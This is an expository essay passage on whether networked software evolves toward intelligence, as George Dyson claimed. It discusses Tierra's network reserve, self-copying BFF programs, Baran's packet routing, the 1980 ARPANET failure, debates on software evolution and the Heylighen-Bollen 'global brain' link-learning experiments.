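Ray's remedy was a larger and more varied environment. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) describes a plan for thousands of computer owners to run Tierra in the background, with programs moving freely between their machines. Processor time would be plentiful where people were asleep and scarce where they were working, so a program might do well by moving around the planet to stay where it was night. To do this, it would need to sense conditions elsewhere and respond to them, and programs that could only copy themselves quickly would be at a disadvantage. Ray hoped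 that the programs would then become more complex by adapting to each other. He compared this to rain forests on white sand, where hundreds of thousands of species have adapted mostly to other living things.

Ray also expected the reserve to yield useful software. Someone who knew only algae could not have imagined corn, and so could not have bred algae into it. He therefore wanted to leave the programs wild and have "digital naturalists" look for any worth domesticating. The programs could not escape, because their code would not run on a real machine.

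Ray's proposal comes close to being an experimental test of Dyson's thesis. Mateosian noted that Dyson's history of symbiogenesis extends to Ray's networked habitat, which Ray was still building when the book came out.

The first three tests, between November 1996 and January 1997, ran for a few days each on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. To start evolution from a more complex program, Ray wrote a new ancestor with ten "cells", strands of the program that run at the same time. Two cells copied the code. The other eight each gathered data about a different machine, and together they selected the best one for the offspring. Ray also set up random disasters that killed everything on a machine, so that only programs that moved could survive in the long run.

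The sensing cells disappeared in every test. At first they stopped comparing machines and just worked through the list. Later the programs lost them altogether and chose destinations at random, even though the readings could have helped them survive. In the December test, 37 per cent of some 500,000 readings came from machines where Tierra was asleep, and any program that moved to one of those would die.

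Ray's colleague Joseph Hart then found bugs in the sensory system, and a corrected version began running on 150 machines on 3 November 1997. This time the sensing cells survived, as Blakeslee reported in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*. The researchers also saw three cases of gene duplication, in which a gene, here a section of code, became two copies that slowly diverged, with one active in the sensing cells and the other in the reproductive cells. Biologists think gene duplication was important in the evolution of complex animals. Freeman Dyson told Blakeslee that the results were "tremendously exciting", but that it was hard to judge the importance of something so far ahead of its time.

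In a later analysis, Ray found that the sensing work had split between two groups of cells, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. He regarded this as the first sign of the kind of increase that lay behind the Cambrian explosion. The increase was modest, since the programs had divided a job Ray had written for them without taking on a new one.

In July 1999, running on thousands of machines was still only a plan. Ray and Hart had not released the network version, because Internet connections were too slow and they could not control who joined during testing. They hoped to release it by the summer of 2000.

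Ray considered two reasons in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* why digital evolution had remained so much poorer than life on Earth. It might not have had enough time and space, or the digital medium might be worse at supporting evolution. The second possibility departed from his 1995 argument that machines built to process information should suit evolution better than carbon chemistry does. If the first is right, Dyson's thesis remains largely untested, since 150 machines are very few compared with the Internet. But the tests count against the simpler hope that evolving code will become complex once it has a network to live in, because Ray had to write the programs' senses, repair them and kill the programs that stayed put before the complexity he had supplied could survive.

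### Self-copying from random code

Every run of Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself, so Tierra can't show how self-copying starts. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, started without such a program. Their main experiment began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes.

The programs are written in BFF, an extension of a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck. BFF's ten instructions move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code until a zero ends the loop. A byte can have 256 values, and the 246 that aren't instructions do nothing when the computer reaches them, so most of a random program is inert.

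In each round, the computer pairs programs at random and treats each pair as follows:

1. It joins the two programs into one string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string from the beginning, for at most 8,192 steps. Instructions and data share the same string, so the code can overwrite itself and its partner.
3. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup.

The system has no fitness function, so no rule scores the programs and favours high scorers. It also has no reaper to delete programs, and the number of programs never changes. A program becomes common only by writing copies of itself over others.

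In some runs, a program appears that overwrites whatever follows it in a pair with a copy of itself, and its descendants take over the soup. The group detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one string compress well, unlike random bytes. They found a takeover within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. In one run they labelled every byte to trace its origin, and found the first self-copier at about round 2,355. Zeros then spread through the soup before a new family of copiers took over.

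To test whether these soups contained a copier from the start, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 soups for only 128 rounds. Just 3 of them had a takeover. When they planted one hand-written copier in each soup, 22 per cent had a takeover in the same time. If copiers that arise by chance take over about as often as the planted one, only about one soup in 70 had a copier that early (0.3 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.4 per cent).

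Takeovers were about as frequent when the group turned off random mutation, which the standard runs included at a rate of 0.024 per cent. When the group also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance to remove any further randomness, the share of runs with takeovers rose to about 50 per cent. They concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, rather than through random mutation.

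Copiers seem to arise easily in languages where a short program can copy itself. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the partner program, and copiers took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the group never saw a copier arise, even after billions of executions, though one they planted often took over quickly. The shortest copier they could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language.

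In earlier work, Koza found self-copying Lisp programs by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). Fontana let functions act on each other at random, and they often all ended up as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so it copies itself when applied to itself. These self-copying programs can be far smaller than the millions of parts von Neumann guessed his automaton would need, but they only have to copy a string, whereas his automaton had to build a machine from a plan.

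### Do the copiers arise by symbiogenesis?

Agüera y Arcas argues for symbiogenesis in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, which Ashford and colleagues cite as more comprehensive than the paper. On this view, pieces of code that formed separately combine when they interact, and the copier that takes over is made up of them. Ashford and colleagues also cite the book for a parallel in biology, where only a small part of the human genome codes for proteins and a much larger part consists of viruses that have become part of it.

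The best support comes from the Forth soups. The one-byte copier appeared first, and a program that copied whole strings soon developed from it. A simple copier became part of a more complex one, as Barricelli's theory requires.

Agüera y Arcas, however, has since co-written a serious objection to the 2024 BFF experiments. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) point out that those experiments detected copiers only once they had taken over, but a copier might appear in one way and spread in another. They therefore built a test for single programs. They place a program in front of random bytes and run the pair, then place whatever it wrote in front of fresh random bytes and run that, and so on for five runs. They repeat the whole chain several times, and the program passes if the results agree on at least 48 of the 64 bytes.

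This allowed them to compare the soup with blind search, by counting how many programs they had to test on average before they found a copier:

| Source of the programs | Programs tested per copier |
|---|---|
| BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that BFF soups write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
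| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it lets programs start more easily with the two pointers exactly one program length apart. With this value, random search needed only about a fiftieth as many programs as the soup. Gradual mutation could also outperform the soup. When the group used the same proportions but changed only about one byte in 200 at each step, it found one copier per 1.9 million programs.

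These results depend heavily on the proportions of byte values, which people chose because they knew what a copier needs. With all values equally likely, gradual mutation at that rate took 950 million programs to produce a copier, 190 times as many as the soup. The soup therefore does some useful searching, partly by making helpful bytes more common. But making bytes more common is not symbiogenesis, and random strings with the soup's own byte proportions yielded copiers about three times as fast as the soup.

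Knierim and colleagues also directly tested the role of joining. They counted a merger whenever bytes that no program had copied together before were copied in one piece, and they cancelled any interaction that built on too long a history of mergers. Copiers still appeared, only somewhat more slowly even under a very tight limit, but they could no longer take over the soup. When they blocked all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, 40 per cent of runs still produced a copier within 50 million rounds.

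In BFF, a copier can arise without a history of programs joining together, though it needs other programs to spread. But this spreading is a poor example of symbiogenesis, because a lasting union needs a partner that survives, and the copier writes over its partner. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call the partner "food" in their 2024 paper. Knierim and colleagues believe that living things benefit greatly from recombining their genes, but they don't think that pairing programs in BFF is a good model of it. They regard finding a better one as an open problem.

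### Tasks and variation that people supply

The soups keep changing after a self-copying program takes over. When Forth programs on a grid could interact only with their neighbours, one copier soon filled the grid, but many rounds later several different copiers were competing there. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call such dynamics increasingly complex. But their measure of complexity mostly detects repetition, so a soup filled with copies of one random string would score highly. The changes they describe in BFF and Forth help programs copy themselves or survive other copiers, but do not solve any other problem.

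Experimenters who wanted programs to do more than copy themselves built in a reward for it. Barricelli let the winners at Tac-Tix reproduce. Avida, a system similar to Tierra, gives programs extra running time for performing computations unrelated to copying. This gets around the obstacle that Ray identified, because a longer program can earn the time it needs to copy itself. However, the experimenter decides which computations earn a reward. Adami (1994), in *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems*, found that populations in Tierra adapt in sudden steps to whatever environment they encounter. That would explain why programs become fast copiers and little else when the environment rewards only copying.

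Ray disliked rewards of this kind. He argued that artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection, because freely evolving programs find ways to exploit each other that no experimenter would think of. The parasites in Tierra support him on that point, but they did not prevent the eventual stasis.

People can also supply the variation, as Knierim and colleagues did by choosing how often each byte value should occur. This made their random search about 300 times faster than with all values equally likely. Using a language model to write the variants takes this idea much further. The model is trained on programs that people wrote for a purpose, so its changes are far more likely to work than a flipped bit. Such a system might keep improving for a long time, but that would not show that undesigned evolution can do the same, because every variant would already contain human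 design.

These experiments support Dyson's claim that code can begin to copy itself and evolve without a plan. They offer much weaker support for the idea that its abilities will keep growing if nobody supplies a task or useful variations. Unlike a soup of programs, Dyson's network includes people, so code can succeed there for many reasons besides copying itself quickly, but those reasons come from purposes people already have.

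## Packet networks and the spread of software

Barricelli and Ray ran their evolving programs in memory set aside for the purpose. Dyson's thesis is about the working network, where code spreads because people have a use for it. That network sends messages in packets, a method that the engineer Paul Baran worked out in the early 1960s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force.

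### A network without a centre

Baran wanted several hundred communication stations to be able to reach each other after a nuclear attack, and *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) compares three layouts for connecting them. In a centralised network every station connects to one hub, so destroying the hub cuts everyone off. A decentralised network joins several of these star-shaped networks into a larger one. It doesn't depend entirely on one point, but losing a few hubs can still break it up. In a distributed network every station links to several neighbours and none is central. Baran had presented the idea to Air Force audiences in the summer of 1961, and the 1964 volume was the first of eleven.

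Extra links let a distributed network survive more damage, and Baran wanted to know how many were enough. He measured them by redundancy level, which is roughly the number of links per station. Level 1 has just enough links to connect every station. A square grid is at level 2, because each station has four neighbours and each link joins two stations. At level 3 a station has about six neighbours, and at level 4 about eight.

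Baran simulated attacks on 324 stations in an 18-by-18 array. He gave every station the same chance of destruction, then measured the share of stations that survived and could still reach the largest connected group. If that chance is 50 per cent, even a perfect network will keep only about half its stations. At around level 3, the simulated network lost very little beyond the destroyed stations, even in very heavy attacks. More than three or four links per station brought little extra benefit. The links could also be out of service half the time without much harm, as long as the stations worked. But each network quickly split into pieces when attacks exceeded a certain strength.

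These results are for networks in which a message can take any surviving route. Baran also tested the more common method of giving each pair of stations three fixed, separate routes, and it did much worse because a fixed route works only if every station on it survives. If a route passes through ten stations that each have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, the whole route has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰). The chance that at least one of three such routes survives is only about 29 per cent.

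The stations therefore had to find new routes after an attack, without a control centre that the enemy could destroy too. Baran proposed cutting all traffic, including speech, into standard blocks of perhaps 1,024 bits, which engineers now call packets. Each block carries the addresses of its sender and receiver, and a handover number that starts at zero and goes up by one whenever a station passes the block on. Routing then works as follows:

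1. Each station keeps a table with a row for every other station and a column for each of its own links.
2. When a block from San Francisco arrives on a link, its handover number gives the distance to San Francisco by that link, counted in steps. The station records the lowest number so far.
3. To send a block to San Francisco, the station picks the link with the lowest number. If that link is busy or destroyed, it immediately uses the next best one. Baran compared the block to a hot potato, which nobody wants to hold.

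Baran made each entry in the table move part of the way towards the latest measurement, because a table that kept the lowest number for ever would be wrong as soon as a link broke. Suppose an entry is 4, a link breaks, and blocks now arrive by a detour with the number 10. If the entry moves halfway each time, it becomes 7, then 8.5, then 9.25, and the station will soon use another link. Moving only part of the way also limits the damage that one faulty block can do to the table.

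In a simulation, 49 stations that started with empty tables were routing traffic efficiently within half a second of simulated time. A station that moved to another part of the network only had to send a few seconds of dummy traffic for the other stations' tables to adjust to its new position.

Baran's network shows a modest form of collective intelligence, since no station has a map but together the stations find good routes and adapt to damage. It also gives Dyson something he could not get from Hobbes, a system that works without central control. However, the network does have a designer, since Baran chose the rule for each station to produce this result and tested whether it did.

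### The ARPANET failure of October 1980

The failure of the ARPANET on 27 October 1980 is a better example of behaviour that nobody designed. The ARPANET was a packet network funded by ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, and the Internet later grew out of it. Small computers called IMPs forwarded its packets, and for a few hours that day almost none of them could communicate reliably with any other. Eric Rosen explains what happened in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (1981). He worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company whose engineers diagnosed and stopped the failure.

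Each IMP issued a status message, or update, one to twelve times a minute, listing its working links and the average delay on each. When another IMP received an update newer than the last one from the same source, it recorded the update and sent it to all its neighbours. It discarded older updates. A new update usually reached every IMP in about a tenth of a second.

The IMPs used numbers to tell new updates from old ones. Six bits allow the numbers 0 to 63, and after 63 the numbering started again at 0. An update numbered *n* counted as newer than one numbered *m* in either of two cases:

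- *n* was greater than *m*, by 32 or less.
- *n* was less than *m*, by more than 32.

Update 2, for example, counted as newer than update 60, because the numbering had probably started again between them. This was normally safe because, even at twelve updates a minute, an IMP took more than five minutes to use all 64 numbers, and its old updates disappeared long before then.

On 27 October, three updates from a single machine, IMP 50, were circulating at once, numbered 8, 40 and 44. Update 44 counted as newer than 40 because it was greater by 4, and 40 counted as newer than 8 because it was greater by exactly 32. But 8 also counted as newer than 44 because it was less by 36. An IMP that had recorded 8 would therefore accept 40, then 44, then 8 again, and send each one to all its neighbours every time. The IMPs spent most of their processing time and memory on these three messages and had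 too little left for anything else.

The engineers at the control centre could tell that the trouble was not confined to one area because they were getting a flood of phone calls from all over the country. They restarted several IMPs in their own building, and these machines worked well until they were reconnected to the network. This suggested that bad updates were circulating, since a restarted machine would get them back from its neighbours. The engineers examined copies of several IMPs' memories and found them full of updates from IMP 50, in the order 8, 40, 44, 8, 40, 44.

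IMP 50 had broken down just before the failure and was off the network, so the other IMPs could safely ignore it. The engineers sent out a patch that made them do so, and the network recovered. The engineers had found this fix within an hour, but applying it took several more because they could reach most IMPs only through the network that had failed.

Rosen found the likely cause by writing the numbers in binary, where 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000. Each number is the previous one with a single 1 changed to 0, and the three updates were otherwise identical. IMP 29, a neighbour of IMP 50, had a hardware fault that made it drop bits in this way. Rosen concluded that there had probably been only one real update, number 44, and that one of the two faulty machines had damaged its number twice. The IMPs checked packets for errors in transit, but when they resent an update they rebuilt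 it from a table in memory, which they did not check on every use. The hardware also had a check for dropped bits, but the engineers had turned it off because of false alarms.

To prevent a repeat, the company decided to change "32 or less" in the first case to "less than 32", so that 40 would no longer count as newer than 8. Rosen warned that related failures might still occur. The numbers 8, 36 and 44 still form a loop under the new rule, and dropped bits could turn 44 into either of the other two.

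The episode resembles Barricelli's world, where a number could multiply only when different numbers were present. With only two of the three updates, one would have replaced the other and the copying would have stopped. Together, the three kept one another in circulation, even though the routing program was working correctly. Unlike Barricelli's numbers, however, the updates never changed again, so nothing evolved. The network gained no ability from the copying, which only stopped it from working.

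### Dyson's history of software

Dyson sees packet networks as a late stage in a longer history, in which simple pieces of code joined into larger ones. In the extract on Edge, he calls these larger pieces symbioorganisms, a word he borrows from Barricelli. The history begins with order codes, the basic instructions a computer can carry out, such as adding two numbers. Programmers combined order codes into subroutines, short, reliable sequences that any program could reuse. Subroutines became the basis of programming languages.

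Operating systems, which manage a computer and the other programs on it, existed by the 1960s. IBM's OS/360 took 5,000 programmer-years to write and debug, and many smaller programs soon depended on it. Languages and machines also depended on each other. John Backus, the main author of the language Fortran, observed that the success of some programming systems depended on how many machines they would run on. Dyson adds that machines that still used dead languages became extinct.

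He gives these figures for the growth of software and memory:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code supplied with one IBM system | 6,000 lines (650 computer, 1954) | 2 million instructions (OS/360, early 1970s) |
| System software from all major manufacturers | 1 million lines (1959) | 100 million lines (1972) |
| Random-access memory in use worldwide | 1,000 megabytes (1966) | 10,000 megabytes (1971) |
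| Average price of memory per byte | $4.00 (1966) | $1.20 (1971) |

In the 1970s, manufacturers started producing microprocessors by the thousand and then by the million. Software now spread on floppy disks, and its spread no longer depended on IBM releasing a new mainframe. Software producers copied, combined, borrowed and stole each other's code, and a useful program such as the spreadsheet VisiCalc, released in 1979, could spread very fast. Dyson writes that "corporations came and went, but successful code lived on".

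Packet protocols, the rules by which computers exchange packets, began a third stage. Dyson calls them "a particularly virulent strain of symbiotic code". A computer needs the protocols to join the network, and each computer that joins makes the protocols more useful to adopt. Programs could now spread at the speed of light and run in millions of places at once.

Dyson expected the next step to come from languages such as Java, whose programs can run on many kinds of machine. Programmers build these programs from objects, which bundle code with the data it uses. He thought that objects would combine into larger structures across the network, much as order codes had combined into subroutines. He acknowledged that earlier languages of this type had failed on desktop computers, but suspected that the Internet would suit them better.

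The total amount of software from the major manufacturers increased a hundredfold in 13 years, doubling about every two years. This growth doesn't show that software evolved, since the figures would be the same if engineers had planned every line.

A study of Debian, a free operating system, gives Dyson better support. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela, 2020) examined Debian's 14 stable releases up to June 2019. The system consists of packages from many developers, and most packages need others to work. The first release had 486 packages, and the number has grown exponentially since. A package depended on an average of 1.5 others in the first release and about 4.75 in the eighth. At first about 80 per cent of packages had no other package depending on them, but this share fell steadily as developers built on each other's work.

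Villegas and colleagues also tested how well each release withstood damage. In each of many trials, they removed one random package and everything that depended on it. On average, the share of the system that failed shrank over successive releases. The packages also formed increasingly distinct clusters, which were far more distinct than those in random networks where each package kept the same number of links. Debian resembles the networks through which genes in bacteria and yeast switch each other on and off in several of these respects, but differs from them in other aspects of its hierarchy.

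Debian's developers wrote their packages for their own reasons, yet the collection developed an orderly structure that Villegas and colleagues describe as self-organised. This is the kind of joining Dyson had in mind, since packages useful by themselves became parts of something larger. However, the structure was partly planned, because Debian's policy manual sets rules for how packages fit together. The collection's order and robustness also do not make it intelligent.

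### Hosts, molecules and programmers

The chief objection to Dyson's history is that people write and copy software on purpose. Dyson replies that software resembles DNA copied by a host, a comparison that relies on his father's hypothesis that life began twice.

Freeman Dyson observed that every organism has two kinds of component, proteins that do the work and nucleic acids that carry the instructions. He compared them to hardware and software, and took the division as evidence of two separate origins. Both origins were unlikely, but two unlikely events are much more plausible if they can happen at different times. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any given year, the chance of both happening in the same year is one in a trillion. But if the first can last until the second occurs, both will probably have happened within a few million years. In his simple mathematical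 model, several thousand molecular units had a reasonable chance of passing from disorder to a self-sustaining order before genes existed.

George Dyson begins his account of the machines with the computer that von Neumann built in Princeton. In the summer of 1951 it ran a calculation for the hydrogen bomb around the clock for about 60 days, and the engineers found only about half a dozen errors. One of them, Julian Bigelow, said that the computer had "come alive". In Dyson's terms, this was metabolism without replication. Two years later Barricelli filled part of the same machine with numbers that copied themselves.

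But computers and code did not have separate origins. By Dyson's own account, von Neumann and his colleagues Arthur Burks and Herman Goldstine worked out order codes in their reports for a machine they were still planning to build. The probability argument doesn't apply either, since neither computers nor code arose by chance. The hypothesis may still be right about the origin of life. The comparison between software and DNA doesn't depend on it, because a program can spread through its hosts as a virus does, however it began.

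Another weakness of the comparison with DNA is that computers copy software too accurately. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, puts the error rate of DNA at about one letter in 100 million per generation, or about 30 new errors in a genome of 3 billion letters. Computers check their copies and correct nearly all errors, and an error that gets through is more likely to crash a program than improve it. A million copies of one version are therefore identical, so selection among them has no effect. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, consider most computer viruses only marginal cases of evolution because they multiply at different rates but do not mutate.

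Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accepts that programmers write the new versions of a program but still considers the process Darwinian. In *The Coevolution*, Lee (2020) uses the term "digital creationism" for the belief that every feature of a technology comes from a deliberate human decision. He once thought of his programs as his own creations, but he now compares this to being proud of groceries he had only carried home from a shop that farmers, drivers and factories had supplied. His few lines of code rely on languages, tools and libraries that other people made. In his view, people are the source of mutation, the technologies that spread best survive, and those technologies then shape the people who make the next changes.

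In *Is software the result of top-down intelligent design or evolution?*, Lee (2018) borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Each builder copies an existing boat, but nobody copies the bad ones because they sink, so one could say that the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Snapchat in the same way. He accepts that engineers plan a lift controller or an aircraft's control system from the top down, but he thinks most large software is a mixture of planning and evolution.

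Lee is right that a programmer controls much less than the word "designer" suggests. He also argues that evolution assisted by people is still evolution, since predators assist it too by killing off the less fit. But predators affect only which variants survive, while programmers also produce the variants, with a result in mind. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, and that engineers can make large leaps because they have some idea in advance of what a change will do.

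Yudkowsky's essay helps separate the programmers' contribution from selection's. He uses an equation by the geneticist George Price. In its simplest form, the average of a characteristic changes in each generation by its covariance with relative fitness. Suppose half of all copies of a text editor have a spell-checker. Those copies spread at 1.2 times the average rate and the rest at 0.8 times. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the share with a spell-checker rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The equation describes only how the spell-checker spreads once someone has written it.

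According to Yudkowsky, selection can build something complex by itself only if several conditions all hold through many generations. Things must copy themselves, differ substantially in both their characteristics and how much they reproduce, and pass on those characteristics accurately. The characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction, and new members must frequently replace a large part of the population.

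Yudkowsky argues that companies fail this test because a company's offspring barely resemble it. Software inherits traits much more reliably, since computers can copy code exactly for as long as anyone wants it, but it goes through too few generations. He calculates that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, whereas Debian had 14 stable releases in about 25 years. The correlation between a program's traits and its spread is also unreliable, because a program may spread through advertising or because it came with the computer.

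Software improved quickly because programmers designed most of the improvements. Yudkowsky makes this point about companies by counting bits of information. A design that people work out may contain thousands of bits, and learning whether the company later went bankrupt adds only a few. If users try eight text editors and keep one, their choice supplies three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one from eight. The editor they keep may contain millions of bits. Selection by users and firms decides which programs last, as Dyson says, but it can't account for most of what is in them.

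Selection may still be dangerous even if it builds nothing complex. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined self-copying machines with a switch that stops the copying. If one machine's switch breaks and its offspring inherit the fault, that single change is enough to make them multiply without limit. Similarly, in the ARPANET failure, two dropped bits were enough to stop a national network.

### The 1997 forecast and how AI was built

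Dyson expected objects to roam, reproduce and run freely across the network. Leonard's article in Salon described the prospect as bundles of code that move from machine to machine and constantly mutate. Browsers now download small programs with most web pages, and Lee's article in Communications of the ACM compares the way programmers combine such modules to interbreeding. But these programs go where a page or a programmer calls for them, and they arrive unchanged. The clearest examples of code that spreads by itself are worms and other malicious programs, whose authors designed them to spread.

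The software on the network has also become more uniform than Dyson's picture suggests. Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet*, observe that Windows, macOS and Linux dominate networked computers and that their networking code changes slowly. One reason is that existing applications rely on the old interfaces. Another is that devices along the route often accept only traffic that fits a narrow reading of the protocols. The third reason, which they admit is controversial, is the success of open-source software, because developers reuse existing code instead of writing their own.

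Madhavapeddy and colleagues compare this reuse to the way bacteria take up genes from other cells. The comparison is close to Dyson's account of how code grows by joining, but on the Internet reuse has helped to reduce variety. A flaw in one dominant program can expose millions of machines, and attackers have taken over such machines within minutes. The group therefore proposes that computers deliberately mutate their software while still following the shared protocols. Similarly, when a single organism filled Barricelli's ring, he had to vary the rules himself to get evolution going again.

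Companies trained the most capable AI models of 2026 on large numbers of computers under their own control, so these models did not come from roaming objects either. Engineers choose the structure of an artificial neural network, the data and a measure of error. A training program then adjusts billions of numbers in the network, a little at a time, to reduce the error. Dyson was wrong about how such AI would develop, since these models came from laboratories and no separately useful programs had to join together to form them.

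Dyson was closer to the truth about how much of the result people would design. Nobody wrote those billions of numbers by hand, and Boudry and Friederich describe engineers' understanding of AI systems as far from perfect. MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006) presented design and evolutionary search as diverging routes to an AI more intelligent than people, and associated design with predictability and control. Trained models don't fit neatly into either category. Engineers design the search but not what it finds, so they lose some of the predictability that designed systems usually have.

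But a model that nobody wrote by hand can still be designed. A company decides what the model should do, tests it, and retrains it if the results are poor. Boudry and Friederich aptly compare this to domestication, since people bred tame dogs from wolves without knowing what a gene was. Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AI systems that escape human supervision and reproduce on their own, which would be much closer to the evolution Dyson had in mind. The companies also did not plan most of the text their models learned from, because people had written it for each other, much of it on the Web.

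## The Web and its users as one learning system

Dyson's candidate for a higher intelligence is the Web together with its users, so the people who write for the Web and follow its links are parts of it. Several other writers of the 1990s also expected a mind to form from networks, but they differed from Dyson on who would benefit from it or who would steer it.

The American biologist Gregory Stock published *Metaman* in 1993, with a subtitle about humans and machines merging into a global superorganism. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen describes the book as a popular account of how technology ties each person more closely to others. Dyson also makes people part of the larger organism, but in his three-player game the machines may win and people lose, whereas a merger need not have a loser.

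The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", for a NASA symposium. The version titled *Technological Singularity* lists several ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence, and one is that large computer networks and their users "wake up" together. Vinge thought human competitiveness made the singularity inevitable, but that people could still make it less harmful by setting the initial conditions. Dyson leaves less room for this because he thinks the process began long ago.

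Kevin Kelly, a magazine editor, was the most cheerful about losing control. In *Out of Control* (1994), he describes automation as a one-way shift from human to automatic control. He argues that people gain from it because they could never have made full use of energy, materials or information while keeping all the control themselves. He thinks the main psychological task of the twenty-first century will be "letting go, with dignity". Dyson expects much the same shift but does not recommend it.

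Heylighen complained that none of the proposals he had read, including Stock's, was very clear about how a network would learn, think or solve problems. He and his colleague Johan Bollen, at the Free University of Brussels, tried to supply a mechanism.

### The global brain

*Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history of the idea, uses "global brain" as a metaphor for a collectively intelligent network that is now forming. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, wanted to turn the metaphor into a design. They compared links between web pages to associations between ideas in human memory. By this comparison, the Web of 1996 was a huge memory that could not learn by itself, because it gained a link only when somebody added one, and nobody could survey its millions of pages.

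Their remedy was to let the Web strengthen the links that people used and weaken those they ignored. Software could then search along many links at once. In their example, a dog owner wants to know why the dog keeps licking a mirror. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" would miss a page about animals that like to touch glass, but a search that spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass" would find it. They hoped the Web might eventually discover general rules that nobody had entered, for instance that mirror-licking is a symptom of some disease.

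Heylighen and Bollen expected users to benefit, since knowledge does not lose value when people share it. They accepted that users would join a system "they only partially control", and suggested that anyone who wanted answers from it might have to answer questions in return. They distinguished a super-brain, which needs only shared knowledge, from a super-organism, whose members would also need common goals and values. They thought it impossible to predict whether the Web would produce agreement on these.

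### A network of 150 nouns

In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) tested the learning part of the proposal on a small scale. They made a web page for each of the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. They then gave each of the 22,350 possible links between different nouns (150 × 149) a small random starting strength.

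A visitor began at a random noun and saw the ten nouns to which it had the strongest links. Clicking on the most closely related one opened that noun's page, with its own list of ten. Visitors who found nothing suitable could ask for the next ten. After each click, the program changed the strengths by these rules:

1. **Frequency.** When a visitor goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
2. **Transitivity.** When a visitor goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
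3. **Symmetry.** When a visitor goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

Suppose a visitor goes from "mind" to "thought" and then to "idea". The links from "mind" to "thought" and from "thought" to "idea" gain 1 each, and the link from "mind" to "idea" gains 0.5. The two reverse links, from "thought" to "mind" and from "idea" to "thought", gain 0.3 each. Since every link started below 0.1, a gain of 0.5 lifts "idea" above all the words on the list for "mind" whose links have not yet gained any strength. Later visitors to "mind" can then choose "idea" directly, and if they do, frequency strengthens the link further. If they ignore it, it will move down the list as better links gain strength.

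Transitivity and symmetry therefore supply variation, and the visitors' choices supply selection. At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the final network began with a bonus from transitivity or symmetry, so the program had proposed them before visitors started choosing them.

Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice in 1995, with over 600 participants each time, and used the symmetry rule only in the second run. Participants made about ten choices each on average. Both networks were fairly well organised after only 2,500 choices, and changed little by the end, after some 6,000. In the second run, the top of the list for "mind" developed like this:

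| Rank | Start | After 600 choices | After 4,200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | table | thought | thought |
| 2 | order | idea | idea |
| 3 | figure | research | knowledge |
| 4 | party | problem | view |
| 5 | question | need | education |

The network also divided into nine groups of closely linked words, although the rules dealt only with single links. One group contained "age", "century", "day", "evening" and "week".

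The results were worse for words that few people visited. A word with many links pointing to it drew more visitors, who strengthened those links, which brought still more visitors. In the first run, almost every path ended in the same cluster of words, and words outside it had little chance to develop good links. The symmetry rule reduced this problem in the second run by creating links that led back out of the cluster.

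A related worry is that people tend to choose from the top of a list. On average only one participant in four asked for more than the first ten words, so a link that happened to start near the top might stay there because people could see it. Bollen and Heylighen thought this had not distorted the results much, since the two runs started from different random strengths and ended with similar groups of words. *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* gives the correlation between the two final networks as 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. The networks were similar, but chance, different participants and the added rule could still have had large effects.

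### Did the network match people's own associations?

In their 1996 paper, Bollen and Heylighen judged the links by whether they looked sensible. They later acknowledged that they had no direct measure of the participants' associations to compare with the network. They therefore programmed an artificial user with known associations and had it train 20 new networks with 3,000 choices each. The trained networks' correlation with the artificial user's associations averaged 0.82, and their correlation with one another averaged 0.79.

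They had taken the artificial user's associations from the two earlier networks, and admitted that this looked circular. They answered that any well-structured set of associations would do, because they were testing only whether a network could recover it. This is fair, but the test can't show that the original networks matched real people's associations.

*Mining Associative Meanings from the Web* (Heylighen, 2001) reports two comparisons with people. The first used published word association norms, which psychologists compile by asking many people which word first comes to mind in response to a given word. Few of the answers were among the 150 nouns. The correlations were positive where the data overlapped, but Heylighen did not consider this a reliable validation.

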